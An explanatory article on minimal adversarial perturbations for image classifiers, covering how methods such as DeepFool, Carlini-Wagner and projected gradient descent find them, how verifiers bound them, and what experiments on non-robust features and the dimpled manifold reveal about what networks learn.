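# What the smallest change from one image class to another reveals about a classifier

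## What is the smallest change that turns one class into another?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "plane". Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. Given a photograph that a network labels as a car, a computer can usually find a slightly altered copy that the network labels as a plane. The smallest change from car to plane is the difference between the original and the closest such copy. Researchers also call this difference a minimal adversarial perturbation, because much of the interest in it came from computer security, but it can also be used to find out what a network has learned about cars and planes.

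### Images as points, classes as regions

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers. Much of this research relies on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds small pictures in ten classes, including cars and planes. Each picture has 32 rows of 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the list has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers (Stanford CS231n lecture slides, 2025). ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and networks typically receive its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. In an ordinary image file, each number is a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1, which makes the arithmetic easier.

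If an image had only two numbers, you could plot it as a point on a sheet of paper. In the same way, every possible image with 3,072 numbers is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called pixel space. Changing an image moves its point.

The classifier uses these numbers to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest logit as the label. Suppose that for one photograph the car logit is 4.0, the plane logit is 3.5 and the other eight are far lower. The classifier labels the photograph "car", by a margin of 0.5. All the points that receive this label make up the car region of pixel space. The decision boundary between car and plane is the surface where their logits are equal and higher than the rest.

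### The definition

Write x for the photograph and r for the list of 3,072 amounts to add to it. The smallest targeted change, here the one aimed at "plane", solves this problem:

*Minimise the length of r, subject to the plane logit at x + r being at least as high as every other logit.*

The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1, or x + r would not be a picture. Some authors don't specify a target class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the smallest change as the shortest one that produces any new label. That change is never longer than the targeted one, but for a photograph of a car the new label may well be "truck", in which case we learn little from it about planes.

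The length of r can be measured in several ways. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of r. The L-infinity distance is the largest absolute value of any entry. A bound on the L-infinity distance limits how much each value can change but allows all of them to change at once.

Neither L2 nor L-infinity matches what people would call a big change, and L2 can rate harmless noise as a bigger change than a switch to a different digit. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared pairs of handwritten digits. The closest pair of different digits by L2 was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Adding random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel to another 4 moved it farther, by 4.8, though it was still a 4. By L-infinity, the noisy copy was closer to the original (0.3) than any different digit was (at least 0.76),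 which is one of Goodfellow's reasons for preferring that measure for images.

### A worked example

Finding the smallest change requires a search for most networks, and the search usually gives only an approximate answer. For a linear classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, a formula gives the exact answer.

Let f(x) be the plane logit minus the car logit, so that f(x) = −0.5 for the photograph above. This is again a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the plane weights minus the car weights. Adding r to the image raises f by w·r, and the boundary lies where f reaches zero. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points along w raises f the most. So r must be a multiple of w, and solving for the multiple gives

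r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of w. The length of r is |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

Now suppose that every one of the 3,072 weights in w is either +0.01 or −0.01. Then ‖w‖² = 3,072 × 0.0001 = 0.3072, ‖w‖ is about 0.554, and the smallest change has an L2 length of 0.5 / 0.554, or about 0.90. Because the weights are equal in size, the change spreads evenly: each input moves by 0.0163, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. That is about 4 of the 255 grey levels. (In a file that stores only whole levels, 4 everywhere falls just short, and some 460 inputs have to move by 5.)

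A shift of four levels in one pixel is too small to notice, and it barely changes the logits, since a single input contributes only 0.01 × 0.0163, or 0.00016. But all 3,072 contributions have the same sign, so they add up to 0.5. If each input instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, the contributions mostly cancel, and f typically moves by about 0.009, some 55 times too little. Concentrating the change in fewer inputs would not help either. Even if inputs could swing across the full range from black to white, at least 50 of them would have to do so, at an L2 length of about 7.

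*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that if each of n inputs moves by ε in the most effective direction, and the weights have average size m, the score moves by εmn. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With the same margin and the same weights, ImageNet's 150,528 inputs would each need to change by less than a tenth of a grey level, though training might not produce weights as large when there are more of them.

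Real networks fit the pattern loosely. The shortest label-changing perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found averaged 2.3 percent of the image's length for one CIFAR-10 network and 0.19 percent for GoogLeNet, which was trained on ImageNet. GoogLeNet has more inputs than the CIFAR-10 network, but it also has more classes, so a perturbation can change the label to any of 999 others instead of nine.

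With ten classes, the formula gives the distance to the surface where plane and car tie, but if a third logit is higher still at that point, the true targeted change is longer. When the weights are unequal, the two measures of distance also give different smallest changes. Under L2, each input changes in proportion to its weight, while under L-infinity every input changes by the same amount and the distance becomes |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states the general result for both measures.

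A neural network can behave almost linearly, even though it is not a linear function. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow took a perturbation that changed the label of a car photograph, scaled it by factors from −10 to 10 and recorded the logits. Far from the original photograph, the logits changed almost linearly with the scaling factor.

### What one might expect to see

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) report in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* that the smallest edits that change a classifier's label spread over the whole image. They had hoped that the smallest edit that removes the label "bird" would alter the bird's pixels. Similarly, if a classifier's concept of a plane were the same as ours, the smallest change that turns a car into a plane should add something like wings, or at least alter the car rather than the road.

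A bank can explain why it refused a loan by telling the applicant that it would have approved her if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017) likewise explains a prediction by the smallest change that would alter it. *EMAP* (2019) goes further and argues that features that make up a large share of the smallest change must also have contributed substantially to the original label.

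The linear example shows that this last step is only roughly right. A black pixel has the value zero and adds nothing to any logit, yet if its weight favours planes, the smallest change brightens it as much as any other pixel of equal weight. Since r is always a multiple of w, a linear classifier also has one car-to-plane pattern for all cars, and only the pattern's strength varies between photographs (as long as no value reaches black or white). The pattern therefore cannot add wings positioned to fit a particular car. It may well have more to do with backgrounds. *CS231n_Notes_1.2* (2017), a set of notes on a Stanford course, gives the example of a linear "ship" score that rises with blue at the sides of the picture, where water tends to be.

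Even when a classifier is simple enough for the smallest change to be found exactly, the change can look meaningless to people. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99 percent. This pattern is the most damaging one possible for its L-infinity size, but a human observer would not readily connect it with 3s or 7s.

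Adding wings also takes a large change. Painting a strip of 20 by 4 pixels onto a CIFAR-10 picture, with all three colours changed by half their full range, gives a change with an L2 length of about 7.7, more than eight times the 0.90 of the worked example. A classifier may therefore use wings even if the smallest change doesn't add them, because a smaller change to something else can raise the plane logit enough.

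To identify the cues a classifier uses for planes, we can examine which patterns the smallest change contains and whether they occur in real photographs of planes. People may not find the altered picture more plane-like, because a pattern can be a reliable sign of planes and still be too faint for anyone to see. The length of the change is evidence about the shape of the class regions, including how close the boundary is to an ordinary photograph and in how many directions. A classifier can use sensible cues and still need only a short change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that if the average images of two classes are close together, every linear classifier that separates them with few errors has a boundary close to the data, whatever patterns it relies on.

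### The ostriches of 2013

Christian Szegedy, the Google researcher who first tried this on a large image network, seems to have shared the hope. According to *What are adversarial examples?*, notes on a lecture by Ian Goodfellow, Szegedy wanted to understand how a network worked. He had a computer adjust a picture step by step until the network labeled it as a different object, and the picture hardly changed. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, he dates the discovery to 2011 and recalls that the examples then lay in his drawer for almost two years. Battista Biggio and colleagues published similar attacks on neural networks earlier in 2013.

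Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem in the form above, which is to find the shortest r, measured by L2, for which x + r has the chosen label and remains a valid picture. In their best-known examples, they took photographs of various things that AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, had labelled correctly, and altered each one to move it into the class "ostrich". AlexNet labelled all the altered copies "ostrich", though they looked the same as the originals. The average change was 0.0065 per input value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two grey levels. They picked the examples at random.

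In another experiment, they trained a classifier with only two answers, car and not-car, on top of a network that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images. Small changes were again enough to make it reject photographs of cars that it had recognised. This is weaker evidence about concepts than the ostrich results, because "not a car" has no appearance of its own that the change could have been expected to add.

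Szegedy and colleagues tested whether these changes were accidents of a single training run by feeding images altered for one network to another. They split a collection of handwritten digits in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Changes computed on one network made it misclassify every digit. On the other network, the same images produced 5.9 percent errors, against 2.4 percent for random noise of about the same size. When they magnified the changes by some 60 percent, the second network's error rate rose to 43 percent, while noise of the larger size still gave under 3 percent. The smallest changes were therefore largely specific to the network they were computed on, but their direction also caused errors in a network trained on none of the same images, which pure accident could not explain.

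Early interpretations differed. Goodfellow and colleagues held that such classifiers do not learn "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels and compared them to a Potemkin village, convincing only from the usual viewpoints. A set of reading-group slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, suggests that the network may be doing exactly what it was trained to do. Training rewards correct labels on the training images, which are few compared with the size of pixel space, and does not constrain how the network labels the points between them. The slides also suggest a psychological experiment, with participants recruited online, to find out what an adversarial example for humans would look like.

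## How is the smallest change found?

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the smallest change because each input has the same weight for every image. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others. A computer can still calculate the gradient, which lists how fast a logit rises as each input increases. The gradient can be used in place of the weights close to the current image, but farther away it may be badly wrong.

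The boundary of the car region is therefore curved, and several points on it can each be closer to the photograph than all the boundary points around them. A search that follows gradients may stop at any of these points, with no indication that a closer one exists elsewhere. In 3,072 dimensions, there are too many possible changes to check them all. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) notes that even deciding whether any change of a given size alters the label is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

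### Repeating the linear formula

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear around the current image. For each rival class k, it estimates the distance to the boundary as |f_k| / ‖w_k‖, where f_k is the logit of k minus the car logit and w_k is the gradient of f_k. It moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the label changes. The steps often end right on the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2 percent to push the image across.

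According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), DeepFool can't target a chosen class. A simple variant would keep k fixed at "plane" in every step, then check at the end that no other logit is larger than the plane's.

Here is a small example with an image of only two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that the plane logit minus the car logit is

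f(u, v) = 2u − 2u² + v − 1.

The boundary, where f is zero, is a curve. The gradient of f is (2 − 4u, 1), so the effect of u weakens as u grows. We start from a black image, (0, 0), where f = −1 and the classifier outputs "car".

At the start the gradient is (2, 1), with a squared length of 5, so the linear formula gives a step of 1 × (2, 1) / 5 = (0.4, 0.2). This step would reach the boundary if f were linear, but the u² term cancels part of the increase and leaves f at −0.32. The gradient is now (0.4, 1), with a squared length of 1.16, so the next step is 0.32 × (0.4, 1) / 1.16 = (0.110, 0.276).

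| | u | v | f | Length of the change (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| After one step | 0.400 | 0.200 | −0.320 | 0.447 |
| After two steps | 0.510 | 0.476 | −0.024 | 0.698 |

One more step brings the image to (0.509, 0.500), practically on the boundary, with a total change of length 0.714. The closest boundary point is (0.344, 0.549), which requires a change of length 0.648. DeepFool's change is 10 percent longer because its first step raised u too far and no later step corrects this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest change, but they believed its results were good approximations.

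On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop. The search used by Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds and found changes of almost the same size. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, needed 0.18 seconds, but its changes were five times as large as DeepFool's.

### Trading length against a penalty

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found much shorter changes. The requirement that the label be "plane" is awkward for a gradient method, since the label is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary. They replaced it with a penalty that shrinks smoothly as the plane logit catches up, and minimised

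‖r‖² + c × max(highest other logit − plane logit, 0).

The penalty falls to zero once "plane" is the classifier's top choice. The constant c sets how much the penalty counts relative to length. If c is too small, the best solution leaves the photograph classified as a car. If c is too large, the search enters the plane region by the steepest route and stops farther from the original photograph than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the search for 20 values of c, with 10,000 gradient steps for each, to close in on the smallest value that works.

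To keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, they wrote it as (tanh(w) + 1) / 2, which stays in that range whatever w is, and let the search vary w. They suggest starting from several random points near the photograph, to lower the risk of the search getting stuck. After the search, they rounded the values to whole grey levels. The changes are so small that rounding can undo the change of label, and when it did, they adjusted one value at a time to restore it.

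Szegedy and colleagues also used a penalty, but based it on the probabilities that a network computes from its logits. When a network is confident, a small change in the image hardly affects those probabilities, but it changes the logits almost in proportion. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that the choice of penalty alone could triple the size of the resulting change, and that the penalty earlier papers had mostly used was the worst.

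On their CIFAR-10 network, the change to the easiest of the nine other classes had an average L2 length of 0.17, against 0.85 for DeepFool, a respected method. The network was only 80 percent accurate, and photographs it already mislabelled count as zero. DeepFool's changes were therefore about five times too long on average on this network, and nobody could have told this from its output.

### Searching within a budget

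Projected gradient descent, probably the most widely used search, looks for the strongest change within a fixed size limit, rather than the smallest change that alters the class. At each of many steps, it moves the image slightly in the direction that favours "plane". If the total change r then exceeds the limit, the search moves the image back to the nearest point within it, by clipping each entry of r for an L-infinity limit or scaling r down for an L2 limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes how to train robust networks on the resulting worst-case images.

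A search with a fixed budget tends to use up the whole budget, even when a smaller change would be enough. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) gives the example of a picture that a network labels as a ship. With an L2 budget of 0.5, a search for "plane" ended at a distance of 0.494, but the boundary was only 0.178 away. The change it found pointed 12.7 degrees away from the shortest path to the boundary. Another picture lay 2.14 from the boundary, so a search with the same budget found no answer.

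One way to look for the smallest change is to repeat the search with larger and smaller budgets. The version in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) does this within a single run by shrinking the budget after each success and widening it after each failure.

### Flip points

In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) search for the boundary directly. They define a flip point as an image for which two classes have equal scores and no other class scores higher. A photograph of a car has a closest flip point for each of the nine other classes, such as planes and trucks. To find one, they use general-purpose optimisation software to minimise the distance from the photograph while meeting the conditions on the scores, with the photograph itself as the starting point. On small networks this took under a second per image.

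The software can also get stuck at a local minimum. To check for this, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran three optimisation packages and a program of their own on a network trained to tell CIFAR-10 ships from planes. The programs nearly always arrived at the same point, and some found a closer point than the others for fewer than 5 percent of images. This agreement makes their flip points a reasonable standard for judging estimates that take less computation, although it doesn't prove that no closer points exist. The network was an easy case, though, because it had only two classes and received 200 numbers summarising each picture instead of all the pixels.

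The cheapest estimate of distance is the linear formula applied once, which is the length of DeepFool's first step. On this network it was far too short. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the true distance was about twice the estimate. For images farther away, it was sometimes 20 times the estimate or more. (In the two-number example, the estimate is 0.447 and the truth 0.648.)

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary got much better distances by following the gradient's direction until the label changed. On average, the distance was then 1.06 times that to the closest flip point, although for 7 percent of images the path left the range of valid pictures before it reached the boundary. Even so, if the boundary were flat, an excess of 6 percent would correspond to an angle of about 19 degrees between the gradient and the direction to the closest flip point, and they found that the angle tended to grow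 with distance. The first gradient is therefore an unreliable guide to what the smallest change contains, even where it gives roughly the right distance.

The factor of 20 may not carry over to other networks. This network used smooth, S-shaped units, while most image classifiers use piecewise linear units. In piecewise linear networks, Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly along the path from the original image to the altered one.

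### Upper and lower bounds

The smallest change can't be longer than any working change that a search finds, so a successful search gives an upper bound. The obvious way to improve the bound is to search more. Scionis and colleagues ran seven search methods on 30 robust networks and kept the shortest change that any method found for each image. The best method varied from image to image. For L2, a selection of the methods with a limit of 12,000 passes through the network scored at least 98.4 percent of the full pool's result on every network held back for testing. But this only compares the searches with each other, and all of them may have missed the same shorter change.

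A lower bound requires a proof that no shorter change exists. The proof is easy in the two-number example. The gradient (2 − 4u, 1) is never longer than √5, or 2.236, for u between 0 and 1. Since f has to rise by 1, the change must be at least 1 / 2.236 = 0.447 long. Together with DeepFool's result, this puts the smallest change between 0.447 and 0.714.

Programs called verifiers can put a lower bound on the smallest change. If a verifier proves that the car logit stays the highest for all changes up to some size, then the smallest change that alters the class must be larger than that size. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) distinguishes complete verifiers, which compute the exact range of a network's output over all changes up to a given size, from incomplete ones, which replace the non-linear parts with simpler bounds. Complete verifiers are usually too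 slow for large networks. Incomplete ones are faster, but the slack in their bounds accumulates.

The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on the network and the size of the change. *E-Globe* (2026) reports that on ten images of handwritten digits, fast verifiers' estimates of the worst-case margin between two logits were off by up to 9.69 times the margin's value when every pixel could change by 0.1. The estimates were much more accurate at 0.01. *SDP-CROWN* compared lower bounds with the results of projected gradient descent on networks of increasing size. On a large CIFAR-10 network, an established verifier's bounds were extremely loose, and the new method significantly narrowed the gap but did not close it.

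Verifiers are still improving. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (November 2026) raises the share of images with a proven label by 2 to 11.5% over SDP-CROWN. On most of the benchmark networks, that share comes close to the upper limit set by attacks when the verifier also splits the problem into cases. Part of the remaining gap may come from weak searches. In *E-Globe*'s tests on 100 CIFAR-10 images, projected gradient descent often missed the worst-case margin by more than 0.2, while a slower search came within 0.005 of it.

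We can now be fairly sure how large the smallest change is for some small networks, but for large image classifiers "the smallest change" still means the smallest one anyone has found.

### The measure of distance

Even a perfect search would give different answers for different measures of distance. In the two-number example, the smallest change by L2 is (0.344, 0.549). By L-infinity it is (0.5, 0.5), because raising both numbers equally keeps the larger of the two as low as possible. If we want to change as few numbers as possible, the answer is (0, 1), which turns v from black to white and leaves u alone, since changing only u can't change the class.

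The same happens with photographs. Carlini and Wagner ran a separate search for each measure on their CIFAR-10 network, with targets picked at random:

| What the search minimises | Average result | In a picture of 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.33 | about 1.5 grey levels per value, if spread evenly |
| L-infinity distance | 0.013 | no value moves by more than about 3 grey levels |
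| Number of pixels changed | 13 | 99 percent of the picture stays as it was |

L-infinity and the number of changed pixels each need a different search. Under L-infinity, only the largest entry of r counts, so a plain gradient search lowers one entry until another is the largest, then goes back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% after each success. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so they run the L2 search, freeze the pixel that contributed least, and repeat until the search fails.

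For the same picture of a car, one search returns a faint pattern over the whole image and another returns a dozen recoloured dots. Both answers are correct, so neither should be read as the network's only criterion for separating cars from planes. The length of the smallest change under one measure also can't be used in place of its length under another. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) found that networks' robustness to changes in a few pixels behaved differently from their robustness under L-infinity.

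### A table of distances from cars

To measure how far cars are from each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, we would start with test photographs that one network correctly labels as cars. We would run a targeted L2 search from each photograph to each class, using several starting points, and record the lengths of the changes it finds. A table would then show the typical length for each target class and how much it varies between photographs.

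Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, built such tables for handwritten digits with Carlini and Wagner's search. They averaged over 100 images per class. To save time, they also tried a single image per class, the one with distances closest to the average, and got a similar pattern. They then trained 100 copies of the same network, and the mean distance varied little between copies (a standard deviation of 0.03). Repeating the training is a good check for a table of cars too, since a difference between two classes that disappears in the next copy isn't evidence about cars.

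Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give a complete row for one image, which a network had labelled "3" with 98 percent confidence. Sorted from the nearest class to the farthest, it reads:

| Target digit | 8 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.51 | 2.16 |

The smallest entry is the distance to the nearest other label. Here that label is 8, which is the image's true class. The entries for 5 and 2 are too close to rank because each is only an upper bound. The entry for 4 is more than 13 times the entry for 8. For CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's averages suggest a smaller spread, from 0.17 for the easiest target to 0.51 for the hardest.

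*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) comes closest to a published table for CIFAR-10, listing the average size of the change for all 45 pairs of classes. Changes between birds and cats, and between cats and deer, were much smaller than most. But these figures come from 45 separate networks, each trained on only two classes, so an image being changed from car to plane could not be classified as a truck along the way. The search also followed a single gradient direction, up to a length of 5. It succeeded on an average of 79 percent of test images, and the listed sizes include only those images.

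Other published figures show how often changing one pixel is enough to change an image's class. On one network in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021), cars were among the hardest images to move to another class this way. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) reports similar counts in both directions for most pairs of classes, but changing one pixel turned ships into planes very often and seldom turned planes into ships. The distance from cars to planes may likewise differ from the distance from planes to cars, and measuring the second distance takes a separate set of searches that start from photographs of planes.

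## In an ordinary network, does the change contain anything of the target class?

The change that makes a network label a car as a plane might contain a faint pattern that real photographs of planes also contain, or it might depend on a quirk of that one network that has nothing to do with planes. For an ordinary network, trained only to label its training images correctly, the change looks like noise either way, so inspecting it doesn't settle the question. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by training a new network on images whose labels matched only the changes, then checking whether it recognised real planes.

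### Training on relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They used it to alter every training image towards another class, by projected gradient descent with an L2 budget of 0.5, and labelled each altered image as that class. The altered images look nearly identical to the originals, so to a person they all appear mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on only the altered images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

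In the random version of the experiment, each image moves towards a class picked at random. In the shifted version, each image moves towards the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so planes get the label "car" and cars get "bird". Trucks come last in the list and get "plane", so every training image labelled "plane" is a picture of a truck.

| Training images | Accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on untouched ImageNet images (nine broad classes) |
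|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random version | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted version | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the new network in the shifted version had learned from what people see in the pictures, it would have labelled real planes as cars. It gave the next class's label to only 16.2 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images and the correct label to 43.7 percent, while guessing would get 10 percent right. Only the changes in its training images pointed to the correct labels, so these changes must have carried information that helps to classify real photographs.

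The random version gives higher accuracy but weaker evidence. A change towards "plane" may make an image very slightly more plane-like in ways that people could see if the change were larger. When the labels are otherwise random, a network can learn from even that slight resemblance. In a published comment on the experiment, Gabriel Goh showed that this leak can produce a small part of the accuracy. In the shifted version, the visible content strongly predicts the wrong label, so a leak can't explain the result.

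As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the changes on a robust network, one trained to keep its label under the worst change within a size limit. With the same limit of 0.5, these changes usually don't alter the robust network's label. New networks trained on these images reached 25.2 percent accuracy in the random version and 5.8 percent in the shifted one. In the shifted version, the new network gave 65.5 percent of the test images the next class's label, as we would expect if it had learned from the visible content.

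Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the main result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, getting 62.0 percent for the random version and 33.4 percent for the shifted one.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues explain the result by non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class in real data but that a tiny change can reverse. In their definition, a feature is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. For two classes, let y be +1 for planes and −1 for cars. A feature f is useful if

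average of y · f(x) > 0,

which means that f tends to be higher for planes than for cars. The feature is also robust if the average stays above zero when every image undergoes the most harmful change r that the budget allows:

average of the lowest y · f(x + r) > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if this second average is negative.

Suppose a feature f averages 0.6 for planes and −0.6 for cars. If no change within the budget can move f by more than 0.1, its average stays at least 0.5 for planes and at most −0.5 for cars, so the feature is robust. If some change can always move f by 2, the average can fall to −1.4 for planes and rise to 1.4 for cars, so the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature, because it only measures how well they predict the labels of unaltered images.

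This would also explain why a change computed on one network affects others. Networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images from the shifted version. The designs that learned the most from these images were also the ones that, after normal training, were fooled most often by the original changes.

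They also tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until it produced the same response in a robust network's last internal layer as the training image did. A network trained in the ordinary way on these rebuilt images was right on 85.4 percent of normal test images, and on 48.2 percent after the worst change of L2 length 0.25. A network trained on the original images was right on only 4.5 percent after such changes. How easily a small change alters a label therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

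The removal was incomplete, though. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network trained on rebuilt images correctly classified 2.0 percent of test images after changes of up to 8 grey levels per value, compared with 61.6 percent for a robust network. They concluded that it had again learned non-robust features from the rebuilt images.

A feature can meet the definition without being part of a plane, because the definition requires only that it predict the label. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether such features are real patterns that people cannot perceive or artifacts of deep learning. He compares artifacts to lens flares, which can be useful for prediction even though they aren't in the scene being photographed. The relabelling experiment can't show which they are. Its networks also reached 55 percent accuracy (random version)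 and 44 percent (shifted version) on a newer set of CIFAR-10-style images, so the features aren't peculiar to one test set. But a pattern that comes from how people take or process photographs could also predict labels in both sets.

### An explanation without non-robust features

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) explain the relabelling result by the shape of the decision boundary in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They picture the tiny part of pixel space that natural photographs occupy as a thin sheet (the image manifold). Most directions in pixel space lead off the sheet, to images that no camera would produce. In their account, training first brings the boundary close to the whole sheet and then presses shallow dimples into the boundary, so that it passes just below the photographs of one class and just above those of the other.

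Let height stand for the distance above or below the sheet, and suppose that the first network labels everything above its boundary "car" and everything below it "plane". All real photographs have height 0. If the dimples are one unit deep, and each change moves an image two units, we get:

| | Photograph | First network's boundary | Altered copy | New label | Second network's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
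| Where the cars are | 0 | −1 | −2 | plane | −1 |
| Where the planes are | 0 | +1 | +2 | car | +1 |

The second network trains only on the altered copies. Its boundary must pass above the copies labeled "plane" and below those labeled "car". If its dimples are also one unit deep, its boundary matches the first network's. It then labels untouched cars and planes correctly, although the visible content of its training images never matched their labels.

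If Ilyas and colleagues are right, photographs of planes contain the pattern that the change adds. But in the simple picture of the sheet, no photograph contains it, because cars and planes have the same height.

Shamir and colleagues tested their account on CIFAR-10 cars and planes. They approximated the sheet by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image (here to 128 numbers) and then reconstructs it. They split each label-changing perturbation into a part along the sheet and a part that leaves it. The part along the sheet was less than a fifth as long as the whole perturbation and, on its own, produced only 4 percent of its effect on the logits. When the search for perturbations had to stay on the sheet, their average L2 length was 1.87, compared with about 0.30 when the search was unrestricted and 0.305 when it could not move along the sheet.

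The part along the sheet did resemble the target class. It coloured the ground under a plane blue, like the sea, when the target was a ship, and gave the plane a bird's colours when the target was a bird. The changes therefore contain traces of the target class. People can recognise them after isolating and amplifying them, but they contribute very little to the new label.

This doesn't show that the rest of the change is missing from real photographs. An autoencoder keeps what matters most for reconstructing an image and discards faint detail, which may include non-robust features. The reconstructions were also rough, with an average L2 distance of 7.88 from the originals, far more than the length of the changes. Shamir and colleagues call the two accounts complementary and associate the directions off the sheet with non-robust features. They leave open why changes transfer between networks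 with different designs and training images.

### Textures and hidden shapes

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, provide evidence that real photographs differ in the directions that the changes use. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to its boundary, then calculated the directions in which the boundary curves most, averaged over the images. Each direction is a pattern that can be added to any picture. One CIFAR-10 network labelled almost any picture "frog" once enough of a certain pattern was added. A deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes, for example, received that label. Other patterns moved frogs out of their class. In this respect, these deep networks are surprisingly similar to a linear classifier, which has a single car-to-plane pattern.

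The patterns look like low-level texture, with no clear connection to frogs or any other class, but the networks rely on them to classify ordinary photographs. Jetley and colleagues ranked directions by how much DeepFool's changes used them, then reduced each test photograph to its components in a chosen set of directions. The networks labelled the photographs much more accurately when the set contained the most-used directions than when it contained the same number of little-used ones. This would be hard to explain if cars and planes were alike in the most-used directions, as they are in the simplest version of the dimpled sheet.

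These directions are also partly visible to people. DeepFool found its shortest changes within sets of directions that also preserved the recognisable appearance of the object. Jetley and colleagues conclude that the network responds to this content differently from people, by adding up simple patterns wherever they come from.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that the changes contain recognisable shapes hidden under noise. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and computed changes for each one on 270 networks, ten times per network, with slightly different random noise added to the photograph each time. They then averaged the 2,700 results for each photograph. Averaging largely cancels the noise that differs between networks and keeps whatever the networks have in common.

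Shapes did appear, such as the outline of a shark, but the shapes people recognised were of the original photograph's class, not the new one. Participants who saw only the averaged changes picked the original class out of 20 in 80.7 percent of cases, against 5 percent for guessing. These changes could produce any new label, and they mostly contained a faint negative of the object already in the photograph, which lowers its contrast.

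The shapes also affect the networks' predictions. Four test networks labelled 81.8 percent of the original photographs correctly. When Menn and colleagues applied the averaged change at a strength of about 5 grey levels per value, accuracy fell to 13.2 percent. Applying it only to the object's pixels reduced accuracy to between 32 and 37 percent, while applying it only to the background left accuracy between 61 and 69 percent, even though the background was larger. This partly fulfils Elliott and colleagues' hope that removing the label "bird" would mean altering the bird.

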